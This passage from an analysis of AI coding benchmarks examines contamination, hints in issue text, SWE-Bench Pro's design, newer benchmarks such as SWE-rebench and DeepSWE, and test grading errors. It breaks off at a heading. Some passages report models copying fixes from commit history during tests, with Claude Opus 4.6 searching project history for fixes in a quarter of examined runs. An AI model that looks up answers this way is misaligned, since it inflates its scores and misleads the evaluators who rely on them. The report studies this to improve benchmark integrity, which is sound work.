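Wu and colleagues found much larger relative drops on the tasks rated one to four hours, at least 20% for all ten systems. They infer that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. But Verified has only 42 tasks rated one to four hours, and only 25 of those were clean for most systems. One system with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 of the 42 (33%) and 6 of the 25 (24%). If it had solved two more of the clean tasks, almost the entire drop would disappear. The similar drops across all ten systems are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the systems attempted nearly the same tasks and seven used models from the Claude 4 family.

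Wu and colleagues also report that newer models lose less when the contaminated tasks are removed, and take this as a sign that models are getting better at solving unfamiliar problems. How much less they lose depends heavily on whether the loss is measured as a relative drop or in percentage points. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a relative drop of 42.5%, about four times as large as GPT-5's, but in percentage points GPT-4 lost 9.5 and GPT-5 lost 7.4. Newer models have made real progress, since they solve far more of the clean tasks, but the number of points that may come from having seen the fixes has fallen only slightly.

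BenchChecker could also underestimate contamination because it checks only code. A task counts as clean even if the model was trained on a discussion that explains the fix. A task also counts as clean if the developers rewrote the fix before the training cutoff, even if the model was trained on older copies of the project that contain the original fix.

A model that has seen a fix doesn't always use it. Wu and colleagues identified 30 tasks that the ten systems consistently failed even though the fixes were in the training data. In 16 of them, the systems tried to repair the wrong part of the code. One of these tasks needed a one-line change to a Django function that returns a time zone's name, but a system using Doubao-Seed rewrote a different time-zone function.

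The study doesn't cover the models that now solve nearly all of Verified, but their scores limit how large the difference could be. Claude Opus 5 failed roughly 15 tasks. Even if all of them were in a clean set of 174, it would still score 91.4% on that set, 5.6 points below its score on all of Verified. That limit holds only for a clean set of about this size, and it is weak evidence about memory if Opus 5 had also seen the fixes that BenchChecker counts as clean.

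### When the issue contains the answer

A model may also pass because the issue describes the fix. In one task from Flask, a tool for building websites, a user reports that things go wrong if a component called a blueprint has an empty name, and suggests that Flask should raise a `ValueError` in that case. The gold patch does that, so a model doesn't need to remember the patch to solve the task.

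*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined 251 successful patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4. For 82 of them, or 32.67%, the solution was in the issue or the comments below it. The share was similar in Verified, at 37 of 112 successful patches. Not all of these cases would have helped the model, since SWE-bench normally doesn't show it the comments.

A 2025 thesis version of *SWE-Bench+* revises the figure to 33.47% and finds that another 24.70% of the successful patches are suspicious because the tests are weak. Removing both groups lowers SWE-agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 4.58%. That drop exaggerates the effect of the leaked answers because the calculation still divides by all 2,294 tasks. This counts every removed success as a failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without the hint. The drop also includes the patches removed for weak tests,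 which are a separate problem.

Hints in the issue text seem to help. Wu and colleagues looked at tasks whose fixes were probably not in the training data. The issue suggested a solution in 21 of the 61 tasks that the top ten systems consistently solved, and in none of the 25 that they consistently failed. More than half of the failed tasks also required changes to several files, so hints are probably not the only reason for the difference.

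Users often suggest a fix when they report a bug, so tasks whose issues include a fix are realistic. Passing one shows that the model can carry out a suggestion, which is easier than finding the solution. New or private tasks can have the same problem, because keeping the answers out of training data does not remove them from the issues.

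## How does SWE-Bench Pro's task design differ from SWE-bench's?

SWE-Bench Pro grades answers with hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, but its tasks require much larger code changes and cover more projects and programming languages. Each task also includes a list of what the finished code must do. When Scale left those lists out, two of the best models of 2025 solved only about a third as many tasks.

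Scale also tried to pick code that models had not seen in training. It chose public projects whose licences might deter AI companies from using them, and it obtained private code from startups. The private code protects against contamination as long as it stays private. There is much less evidence that the licences keep the public code out of training data.

### From commits to tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from pull requests that resolved a GitHub issue, so every task began with a written request. Deng and colleagues start from *commits*, the saved versions of a project's code. They look for two consecutive commits where the newer one fixes a bug or adds a feature, and they give the older one to the system under test.

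The difference between the two versions of the code has two parts. Changes to test files make up the *test patch*, and all other changes make up the *gold patch*. The pair of versions can become a task if the new tests fail on the older version and all the tests pass once both patches are applied.

Professional engineers first set up each project by hand in a Docker image, a package that holds the code and everything it needs to run. An automated check then runs the tests three times with the gold patch and removes any test that doesn't pass every time. This catches the most unstable tests, but a test that fails at random one time in ten still has a 73% chance of passing all three runs. If it stays in, it can cause a correct patch to fail, because a patch must pass every test.

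Human reviewers also remove fail-to-pass tests that are irrelevant to the task description or too broad. If no suitable test is left, Deng and colleagues drop the task. This review could have helped with sympy-18199, the Verified task whose tests cover three issues while its description covers one. Removing a test makes false rejections less likely, but it also makes an incomplete patch more likely to pass.

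Apart from these deletions, Deng and colleagues left the developers' tests unchanged and rewrote the task descriptions to fit them. One commit had only the message "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". vCard is a file format for address books. They expanded the message into a full bug report, explaining that the app imports vCard 2.1 and 3.0 files but rejects version 4.0, so users can't bring their contacts over from newer devices. They also listed the steps to reproduce the problem and specified that the importer should ignore any properties it doesn't recognise.

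By rewriting task descriptions, Deng and colleagues can keep unclear tasks that OpenAI's filter for Verified would have discarded. They can also include tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, because they tell the system the function's name. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks from SWE-bench.

### Bigger patches from more projects

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
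|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 |
| Projects | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Tasks per project | No cap; nearly half come from Django | At most 100 |
| Average gold patch | 14.3 lines in 1.25 files | 107.4 lines in 4.1 files |
| Minimum change | None; 161 tasks change one or two lines | 10 lines |
| Task description | Original issue | Rewritten issue and requirements, plus an interface list where needed |
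| Access | All public | 731 public, 858 held-out and 276 commercial tasks |

With a cap of 100 tasks per project, no project can supply more than 14% of the public set, so a model gains little from knowing one project very well. Deng and colleagues call the cap strict in the paper but give the range as "50–100+" on the benchmark's website. The lower end can't apply to the commercial set, whose 18 projects average only about 15 tasks each.

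The average patch in SWE-Bench Pro is about 7.5 times as long as in Verified, partly because Verified's tasks are unusually small. Pro's patches are roughly three times as long as those in the full SWE-bench, which average about 33 lines. Pro's average may also be higher than what a typical task needs, since a small number of very long patches can raise it considerably. Deng and colleagues count over 100 tasks that change more than 100 lines, and 20 to 30 in the public set that change more than 500.

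### Do copyleft licences keep code out of training?

The public and held-out sets come from projects with *copyleft* licences. The best known, the GPL, lets anyone use and modify a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the GPL too. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) points out that this requirement could arguably extend to AI, so a company that trains on such code might have to release the model and its training code under a compatible licence. A company that sells access to a closed model would want to avoid that.

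In the post announcing the benchmark, Deng and colleagues described copyleft code as "highly likely to be excluded from training data". This prediction depends on how companies respond to legal risk, and the size of that risk is unclear. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes the training data for a Dutch language model, notes that the law has not settled whether a model is a derivative work of its training data. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) reports that few disputes over training on code have been resolved. A company that expects to win such a dispute has little reason to exclude copyleft code.

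Some developers filter by licence. Meta kept only code under three permissive licences (Apache, BSD and MIT) for the GitHub part of LLaMA's training data, and the dataset behind StarCoder2 excludes copyleft files. But *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of 18 models, could not confirm whether the developers of the others had used GPL code. An earlier study, *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023), looked at popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid copyleft code. The companies whose models lead on SWE-Bench Pro generally don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check what they filter.

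SWE-bench provides a small piece of evidence that copyleft licences don't keep code out of training data. Pylint, one of its 12 projects, is under the GPL, and Wu and colleagues' BenchChecker results indicated that developers had trained every closed model in the study on all 12. The evidence is indirect and concerns only one project, but it is what one would expect if companies paid little attention to such licences.

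Even a company that filters by licence may miss copies of the code. *AgentSeal*, a forum post by the makers of an auditing tool, reports finding text from the gold patch outside the original project for 234 of the 731 public tasks. Some of these copies are probably in duplicates of whole projects, which would normally keep the licence, but others may be in coursework or datasets that don't mention it. The makers did not know when the copies appeared, and they say their results don't prove memorisation. Their figures also need some caution because they refer to 76 source projects, while the public set has only 11.

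The held-out set has a similar weakness. Scale keeps its 858 tasks secret, but they come from 12 public copyleft projects, so the developers' fixes are on the internet. A model could have seen them in training just as easily as the fixes for the public set. Secrecy does prevent AI developers from practising on the tasks themselves. A model that did much better on the public set than on the held-out set would therefore raise suspicion, and Deng and colleagues reserved the held-out set for this kind of check. Scale does not plan to put the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

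### How private is the commercial set?

The commercial set relies on private code, rather than licences, to avoid contamination. Its 18 codebases come from startups, including some that Scale employees founded and some whose code Scale bought. If the code was never online, no web crawl could have collected it.

Private code should also remove the subtler advantage models get from already knowing a project's files and names. The best models scored lower on the private set than on the public one, but that may be because the startups' code is harder to work with.

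However, Scale can't test outside models without exposing the code to the companies that run them. It has published commercial-set scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During each task, the model reads the description and many of the project's files, and all of that text goes to its provider, so the exposure grows with every provider Scale tests. Scale can withhold the gold patch and hidden tests, but a provider may still end up with a correct solution if its model writes one. Contracts can forbid providers from training on this material, though Scale would find it hard to verify compliance.

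Deng and colleagues seem to have had this risk in mind, since they ran their detailed analyses only on the public set, "to avoid potential leakage with the commercial set". The startups could also cause leaks, for instance by publishing or selling their code.

Because the commercial tasks are secret, outsiders can't inspect them, and OpenAI's 2026 audit covered only the public tasks. Anyone who relies on a commercial score therefore has to trust Scale's own quality control.

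Licences and secrecy are meant to keep the tasks out of training data, but they don't prevent a model from looking up answers during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, reports that its developers modified the official SWE-Bench Pro image so that the model could not read the answers in the git logs. According to The Decoder, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied fixes from the commit history.

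### OpenAI's test for recall

In February 2026, OpenAI tested for contamination more directly by questioning three models to see what they could reproduce. It found some contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious" than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

That is good news for the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the licences worked. The most striking examples from Verified, such as django-11099, involved tiny fixes, which SWE-Bench Pro excludes. Pro's longer patches would be much harder for a model to reproduce, even if it had seen them many times. A fairer test would compare Pro's shorter patches with Verified's longer ones, or measure how much of each patch a model can reproduce. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed for either.

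Popularity and age could also explain the difference. People have discussed and copied Django's code and the older fixes in Verified for years. The three models came out in late 2025, when SWE-Bench Pro was a few months old, so their training data probably contained few copies of its task descriptions.

Newer models may have memorized more public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to build whole programs that already exist as public projects, and measured the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appeared in the original. The highest share was over 98% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, compared with about 33% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks differ from SWE-Bench Pro's, so the results don't show that any model has memorized SWE-Bench Pro, but they make it risky to assume that OpenAI's finding still holds for models released later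 in 2026.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a later set of coding tests, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening several benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, for signs of memorisation. Anthropic left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores.

### What the requirements and interface lists tell the system

Each task description in SWE-Bench Pro has up to three parts. The *problem statement* is the rewritten issue. The *requirements* describe behaviour that the hidden tests check. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement gives the wording. Where relevant, Deng and colleagues add an *interface* list of the functions and classes that the tests use, with their locations, inputs and outputs.

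One example comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every book ever published. Its BookWorm software looks up details such as a book's author and publisher from Amazon and another database, ISBNdb. When neither has a good record, Open Library's entries are incomplete. The problem statement specifies Google Books as a fallback. BookWorm should look up a book there by its 13-digit ISBN, handle missing details, and return nothing if the search finds no match or more than one.

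A developer could build this in many ways, but the hidden tests match Open Library's own implementation. The interface list therefore specifies a function called `fetch_google_book` in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. The function should take an ISBN and return Google's raw response, or `None` if the request fails. Two more functions convert that response into Open Library's format and prepare the record for import. Without the list, a system might write a working function called `get_google_metadata` and fail the tests, as in the Pylint task from Verified.

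The lists also make memory less useful, because remembering a required name is no advantage when the description gives it to every model.

The lists are incomplete, though. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that some descriptions omit things the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired the public set, fixing 391 tasks and discarding 89.

### What happens without the lists?

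Deng and colleagues also ran two models without the requirements and interface lists:

| Model | With the lists | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both lost around two thirds of their successes. (GPT-5's starting score is a little higher than its headline result of 23.3%, so the settings presumably differed.) The drops of 17.5 and 14.5 percentage points are larger than any that Chen and colleagues found when they disguised the code in Verified, although GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 started from much lower scores.

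One reading of this result is that the models kept writing good solutions, but the tests rejected them for using different names or messages. If so, the lists mostly prevent false rejections, and the higher scores are more accurate. Deng and colleagues' description of the tasks fits this reading, since they say that a system should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone.

The other reading is that the lists make the work easier. A requirement can mention a case the system would otherwise have overlooked, and an interface list shows how to divide a large change into pieces. A patch that fails without this help may really be incomplete.

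Both effects probably contribute, but the experiment can't separate them because it removes both lists at once. Giving the models only the function names would help separate them, since a name alone prevents an import error but reveals little about the required behaviour. Engineers could also read the patches that failed without the lists and judge how many would satisfy the original request.

### Who decides what to build?

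The Open Library list shows how much of the design a system can receive in advance. It includes a class called `BaseLookupWorker`, which handles general background lookups, and a separate worker for Amazon. The problem statement doesn't require this structure. Open Library's developers evidently chose to reorganise their Amazon code while adding Google. The list also specifies that the Amazon worker should process up to ten identifiers at a time. An interface list like this one comes close to prescribing an implementation, although Deng and colleagues say that requirements never do so.

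An engineer given only the request for a Google Books fallback would have to make these decisions, which would mean finding out how the existing lookups work, choosing where the new code belongs, and considering whether a third source might follow later. Deciding what to build and how to organise it is a large part of software engineering, and on this task much of that work is done before the system starts.

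Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the added detail may make their tasks too prescriptive, and that their main scores measure how well a model implements a change described to it in detail. That ability is still useful, because many engineers work from a colleague's specifications, and turning one into working code across four files is not trivial.

Removing the lists would not make the test realistic either. An engineer with a vague request can ask the person who made it, or propose a design and get feedback. A system taking SWE-Bench Pro can't do this, so without the lists it would have to guess which of several reasonable designs would pass the tests, and its score would depend partly on luck.

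The trade-off comes from reusing the developers' tests, which they wrote to check one particular solution. Other benchmarks avoid some of it by having people write new tasks and ways to grade them. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, which has brief prompts that allow many acceptable solutions and tests that people wrote for those tasks. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, engineers wrote "intentionally underspecified" questions about projects from SWE-Bench Pro, and the system has to explore the code to answer them. The answers are graded against a list of criteria, so no function name has to match. Writing such tasks takes more expert work than collecting commits, and someone must still decide in advance which answers to accept.

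## What other ways of avoiding contamination have been tried?

Researchers have also collected tasks that are newer than the models, and hired engineers to write tasks whose solutions have never been online. Both approaches make it very unlikely at first that a model remembers the answer, but this protection fades as the solutions become public and newer models train on them. Even when the solutions are new to a model, it may already know the projects well.

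### Collecting new tasks automatically

A benchmark can avoid contamination by testing a model only on fixes written after the model's training ended. Each fix stays new for only a short time, so such a benchmark needs a steady supply of them. It also needs a working copy of each project as it was just before the fix, and these copies are slow to make. Making them for SWE-Gym, an earlier collection of tasks, took over 200 hours.

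In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) automated this work. They searched 2,609 popular Python projects for issues resolved by pull requests that also changed the tests. An agent called RepoLaunch then set up each project. It read the installation instructions, chose a suitable version of Python, then installed packages and ran the tests until they passed or it reached a step limit. A second agent checked the result.

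Old code often fails to install because the project doesn't specify which package versions it needs. The installer fetches the newest versions, which may no longer work with older code. RepoLaunch avoids this by hiding every package version released after the date of the old code. Zhang and colleagues then run the tests several times with and without the fix, and keep a task only if the results are consistent and at least one test goes from failing to passing.

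The first release of their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and Zhang and colleagues planned to add more every month.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at Nebius, a cloud computing company, searched more widely for *SWE-rebench*. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects, and simple filters left around 153,400. One filter removes pull requests linked to more than one issue, which should exclude tasks like sympy-18199, whose tests cover three issues. An open language model then wrote up to three sets of installation instructions per task and corrected them using the error messages. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The checks left 21,336 tasks, which the team published mainly as training material for AI systems. They selected 294 of these for the first version of the benchmark.

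SWE-Bench++, from the company Turing, covers 11 programming languages. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) collected 11,133 tasks from 3,971 projects, including many feature requests. A test for a new feature often calls a function that doesn't exist yet, so the old code won't build with the new tests. Other automatic collectors treat this as an error and drop the task. SWE-Bench++ runs the tests on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the finished code. If only the second version fails to build, it counts the task as a feature request and grades solutions with the new tests that pass on the finished code.

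When those tests depend on a name the issue doesn't mention, SWE-Bench++ adds it to the task description. On a subset of 1,782 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36.2% and GPT-5 solved 34.6%. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is a looser standard than the resolve rate.

### When is a task new enough?

SWE-rebench compares the dates of its tasks with the model's release date. If any task in a batch is older than the release, the leaderboard marks the model's score as potentially contaminated. SWE-rebench uses the release date rather than the *training cutoff*, the last date the model's training data covers, because developers don't always state the cutoff precisely and later stages of training may include newer material.

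This rule is cautious. It treats every task from February as possibly contaminated for GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5, 2026, although the model's training data probably ended months earlier. The drawback is that the newest models, which people most want to compare, have no clean score until enough new tasks accumulate.

By this standard, much of SWE-bench-Live was not new when it came out. Its issues date from January 2024 to April 2025. Most are newer than the tasks in SWE-bench but older than one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

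The choice of date also matters. SWE-Bench++ lets users select tasks by the date of the pull request, but an issue can stay open for years before that, and someone may have suggested the solution in the comments long before the fix. SWE-rebench's rule is safer here because it also checks the date of the issue.

### Do models do worse on newer tasks?

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. All seven scored lower on the new tasks:

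| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination may have inflated some scores on Verified. However, human reviewers had removed unclear tasks from Verified, and nobody did the same for the whole of SWE-rebench. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop on SWE-bench-Live and suspected that models were overfitted to SWE-bench, but the SWE-bench-Live tasks come from different projects and had no human review either.

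The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison, because any flaws in the tasks affect both. The March version gained 4.5 points on Verified but lost 0.6 on the new tasks, as one would expect if its training data included more of Verified but its programming ability had not improved. On SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025, though, the March version was 2.6 points ahead. Differences this small could easily be chance.

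### How much do SWE-rebench scores vary?

SWE-rebench runs its ranked models with the same simple scaffold, five times on each task. Its February 2026 batch has 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% (SWE-rebench, 2026).

The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6's score a standard error of 0.66 points, but this measures only how much the score varies when the model repeats the same 57 tasks. A different month would have brought different tasks, and with so few of them, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 6 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 53% to 77%. Comparing two models is more precise because they attempt the same tasks, but Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 is only half a task.

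SWE-rebench has moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. Around the start of June, TheWinCentral reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 58.9% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. If those scores cover all 110 tasks, the 95% range for the higher one is about 54% to 72%. Larger batches give more precise scores, but their oldest tasks are already a few months old when the batch is released.

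Scores from different batches are not comparable:

| Batch | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 (medium) | GPT-5.4 (medium) | GPT-5.5 (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 48 | 51.7% | 51.0% | – | – |
| February 2026 | 57 | 65.3% | 64.4% | 62.8% | – |
| March–May 2026 | 110 | – | – | – | 58.9% |

Opus 4.6 scored 13.6 points higher on SWE-rebench in February than in January, although the model was the same (the January scores are from AI-Radar). The February tasks may have been easier, but SWE-rebench had also changed its method: it removed an 80-step limit per task, dropped the worked examples from the prompt, and began listing function names for tasks whose tests require them.

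Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, also ran Opus 4.6 in both months and gained only 5.5 points. The step limit and worked examples were part of SWE-rebench's standard scaffold, so they probably didn't affect Claude Code. This suggests the changes to the scaffold account for some of Opus 4.6's gain, though it is hard to be sure with about 50 tasks a month.

GPT-5.5's score is also lower than the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in February, probably because the newer batch of tasks was harder rather than because OpenAI's models had got worse. TheWinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks on every one of five attempts, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4.

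### What is lost without human reviewers

Instead of hiring reviewers, as OpenAI did for Verified, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the ratings of OpenAI's reviewers and used it to label all 21,336 tasks. They tested it on 413 ratings that it had not seen:

| What the model predicts | Correct predictions | Correct if it always gave the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fix takes over an hour | 81% | 76% |
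| Whether the tests are fair | 67% | 56% |
| Whether the issue is clear | 79% | 80% |

The labels therefore help only modestly in finding unfair tests and are a poor substitute for a reviewer who reads the issue. SWE-rebench applies further filters to the tasks on its leaderboard, but some bad ones may remain. In the October 2025 batch, 27.5% of the tasks went unsolved by every model in all five attempts. Some of these may have been too hard for the models of the time and others may have been impossible, but the scores don't show which.

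SWE-Bench++ has a language model check whether each issue matches its tests. It also examines the tasks that strong models fail and removes those where the failure was caused by the setup or a vague description. This should reduce false rejections, but like OpenAI's audit of Verified, it is likely to miss tasks whose tests are too weak.

### Writing new tasks and new tests

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by writing a task, its solution and its tests themselves. For SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in early 2025, they wrote only the tests. The tasks are freelance jobs that a company had paid for. The tests operate the finished app as a user would, so a system can choose its own function names. But the app's code was public, including the original fixes, so new tests did little to prevent contamination. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, groups SWE-Lancer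 with SWE-Bench Pro as benchmarks that emphasise longer, more complex tasks.

DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, also uses new tasks. Its 113 tasks are set in 91 active open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Each task is to make a change that the project's developers had not made. The reference solution is never added to the project, so a model can't have learned it from the project's code.

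In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explains that the company finds its task writers through a platform it runs, where engineers compete to write tasks. Many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write about, so they can judge whether a change makes sense for the project and whether a solution resembles something its maintainers would accept.

The prompts average 2,158 characters, about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, while the reference solutions average 668 lines, roughly five times as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. A system typically changes seven files. The prompts are meant to describe the goal as one engineer might to another and leave the system to work out the steps. SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements and functions often reveal those steps.

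The tests check what the finished code does and are meant not to depend on how the system wrote it. Shi gives the example of a program that lets users attach their own code, known as a hook, to run at a certain moment. The task might be to support both ordinary hooks and ones that finish later, such as a hook that waits for a reply from a website. The tests call a function named `runHook` with each kind and check that the hook ran and that the program waited for the slow one. The system can organise the rest of the code in any way, but it has to use the name `runHook`, so even tests of behaviour require some names to be given in the prompt or the existing code.

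In about two thirds of the Claude runs that Datacurve examined, the model left out part of a multi-part request, for instance by supporting ordinary hooks but not the slower ones.

DeepSWE's prompts also don't say whether the system should write its own tests. SWE-Bench Pro's standard prompt says the tests have been taken care of, and according to Shi, this stopped even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from testing their work. A low score on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore partly reflect that instruction.

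The tasks are not a balanced sample of an engineer's work, and Shi acknowledges that they contain too little bug-finding and reorganising of existing code. Some prompts still hint at a method so that the system can make meaningful progress. Datacurve is considering using a language model for part of the grading to accept a wider range of solutions, but this would introduce the model's own mistakes.

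### DeepSWE scores and who checks them

At launch, GPT-5.5 led the 12 models tested, scoring 70.0% at its highest reasoning setting (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. With 113 tasks, the 95% range for GPT-5.5 is about 62% to 78%. Its 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 is around 16 tasks, a much clearer difference than any among the leaders on SWE-rebench.

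By July 1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on DeepSWE. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was tenth, clearly behind the leaders, though it had been only 3 points behind the top model in SWE-rebench's February batch. DeepSWE's longer tasks may reveal differences that short fixes don't, but the leading models had also changed in the meantime.

These scores come from Datacurve. Epoch AI also publishes them, but copies them from Datacurve's leaderboard, so its figures are not an independent check. Artificial Analysis has replaced its selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE in its coding index, which shows some outside confidence but is not an audit of the tasks. Datacurve reviewed its own tests and found fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro.

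Datacurve sells training data to AI developers, and Shi presents DeepSWE as part of its effort to show that good data improves models. The company therefore benefits if developers accept DeepSWE as a measure of progress and want to do better on it. The tasks may still be good, and other people can examine them because Datacurve's *DeepSWE* download includes the tests and reference solutions. An outside review would be worth more than Datacurve's own.

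### How long does the protection last?

| | Tasks newer than the model | Newly written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the answer | Strong protection if the issue is newer than the model's release | Strong protection for models trained before the tasks came out |
| Knowing the project | Little protection | Little protection |
| Finding the answer during the test | Little protection, because the fix is on GitHub | Good protection until someone publishes the solution; after that, it depends on blocking access |
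| When protection against memory ends | When a model trains on data that includes the fix | When a model trains on data that includes the published solution |

A model that already knows a project has an advantage even on new issues in it. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) includes past tasks from SymPy, Astropy and xarray, three projects also used in SWE-bench. DeepSWE requires its projects to have at least 500 stars on GitHub, so models have probably seen much of their code too. Both benchmarks draw on many projects, so knowing any one of them doesn't help much, but a model trained on most of GitHub could know nearly all of them. Private code protects better against this advantage, as long as it stays private.

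Retrieval is a particular risk for new GitHub tasks, because a task can enter the benchmark only after its fix is public. SWE-rebench turns off web search in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. Junie, another coding tool on the leaderboard, has no such switch, so the organisers checked by hand that it had not relied on web pages "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". That check does not rule out retrieval from the repository itself, which contains the fix.

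DeepSWE runs its tasks without internet access. Since version 1.1, it has also deleted all project history except the starting version and run the tests in a separate environment that the system can't alter. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 searched the project history for a fix in 25% of the runs that Datacurve examined, some of them on SWE-Bench Pro. Deleting the history is therefore a sensible precaution even for tasks with no official fix.

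Both benchmarks protect against memorization only for a limited time. By June 2026, SWE-rebench had published 860 past leaderboard tasks with ready-made environments. This lets other researchers check the results, but it also makes the tasks easy to train on. Once newer models have been trained on them, SWE-rebench can collect new ones cheaply, though each new batch makes it harder to compare scores over time. Datacurve has also published DeepSWE's solutions, and replacing its tasks would cost much more because experts have to write each one. Until it does, DeepSWE's scores will be most reliable for models whose training data ends before May 2026.

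## Do the successors grade correctly?

In its original form, SWE-Bench Pro had tests that rejected many correct solutions and accepted many incomplete ones. Datacurve, OpenAI and Scale AI each audited its public tasks in 2026 and found both problems, but they reported different error rates, and each had a stake in the result. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. OpenAI's models compete on the leaderboard. Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro and benefits if people keep using it.

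Scale ran its audit with another AI company, Reflection AI, and in October they released a repaired version, V2. The repairs mostly address unfair rejections. Incomplete solutions that pass are harder to find, and an academic study suggests they are common in DeepSWE too.

### How errors change a score

Let *p* be the share of attempts that are really correct. Let *r* be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that they accept. Correct patches that pass then make up p(1 − r) of all attempts, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − p)a. The score is the sum of the two:

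observed rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The table shows the result for four models if r is 20% and a is 10%. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Really correct (p) | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% | 4% | 52% |
| 90% | 72% | 1% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The errors raise the weakest model's score by four points and lower the perfect model's by 20. False rejections lower a strong model's score more because more of its patches are correct. The errors also shrink the differences between models. The true gap between the second and third models is 30 points, but their scores differ by 21, because each extra point of correct work adds 1 − r − a, or 0.7 points, to the score.

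Real error rates vary by task and by model. A model that has memorized a function name required by the tests has a lower r than an equally capable model that hasn't. The formula therefore shows which way errors shift a score, but one pair of rates can't be used to correct a whole leaderboard.

### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve published its audit in May 2026, together with DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the model's verdicts with the test results.

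According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These figures are almost certainly shares of all attempts, because they add up to about 32%, which is VentureBeat's figure for the overall share of mistaken verdicts. They can't be a and r in the formula. If the tests had misjudged 8.5% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones, the overall share would be between 8.5% and 24%.

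Read this way, the audit implies much higher error rates. If, for example, half of the 900 attempts passed, removing the false acceptances and adding the false rejections would give a true success rate of 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%. The tests would then have rejected about 37% of the correct patches (24 out of 65.5) and accepted about 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 out of 34.5). Whatever the pass rate was, the average score in the sample would be 15.5 points too low.

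One of the correct solutions failed because the hidden tests tried to import a helper function that existed only in the developers' version, as happened in the Pylint task from Verified.

The figures are less precise than they would be with 900 independent attempts, because all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests and one unfair test can cause many false rejections. If the verdicts depended entirely on the task, the 24% could be off by about 15 points either way. In addition, a language model made the judgements, and no human reviewed them. On DeepSWE, the same procedure found false acceptances in 0.3% of attempts and false rejections in 1.1%.

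### OpenAI's audit

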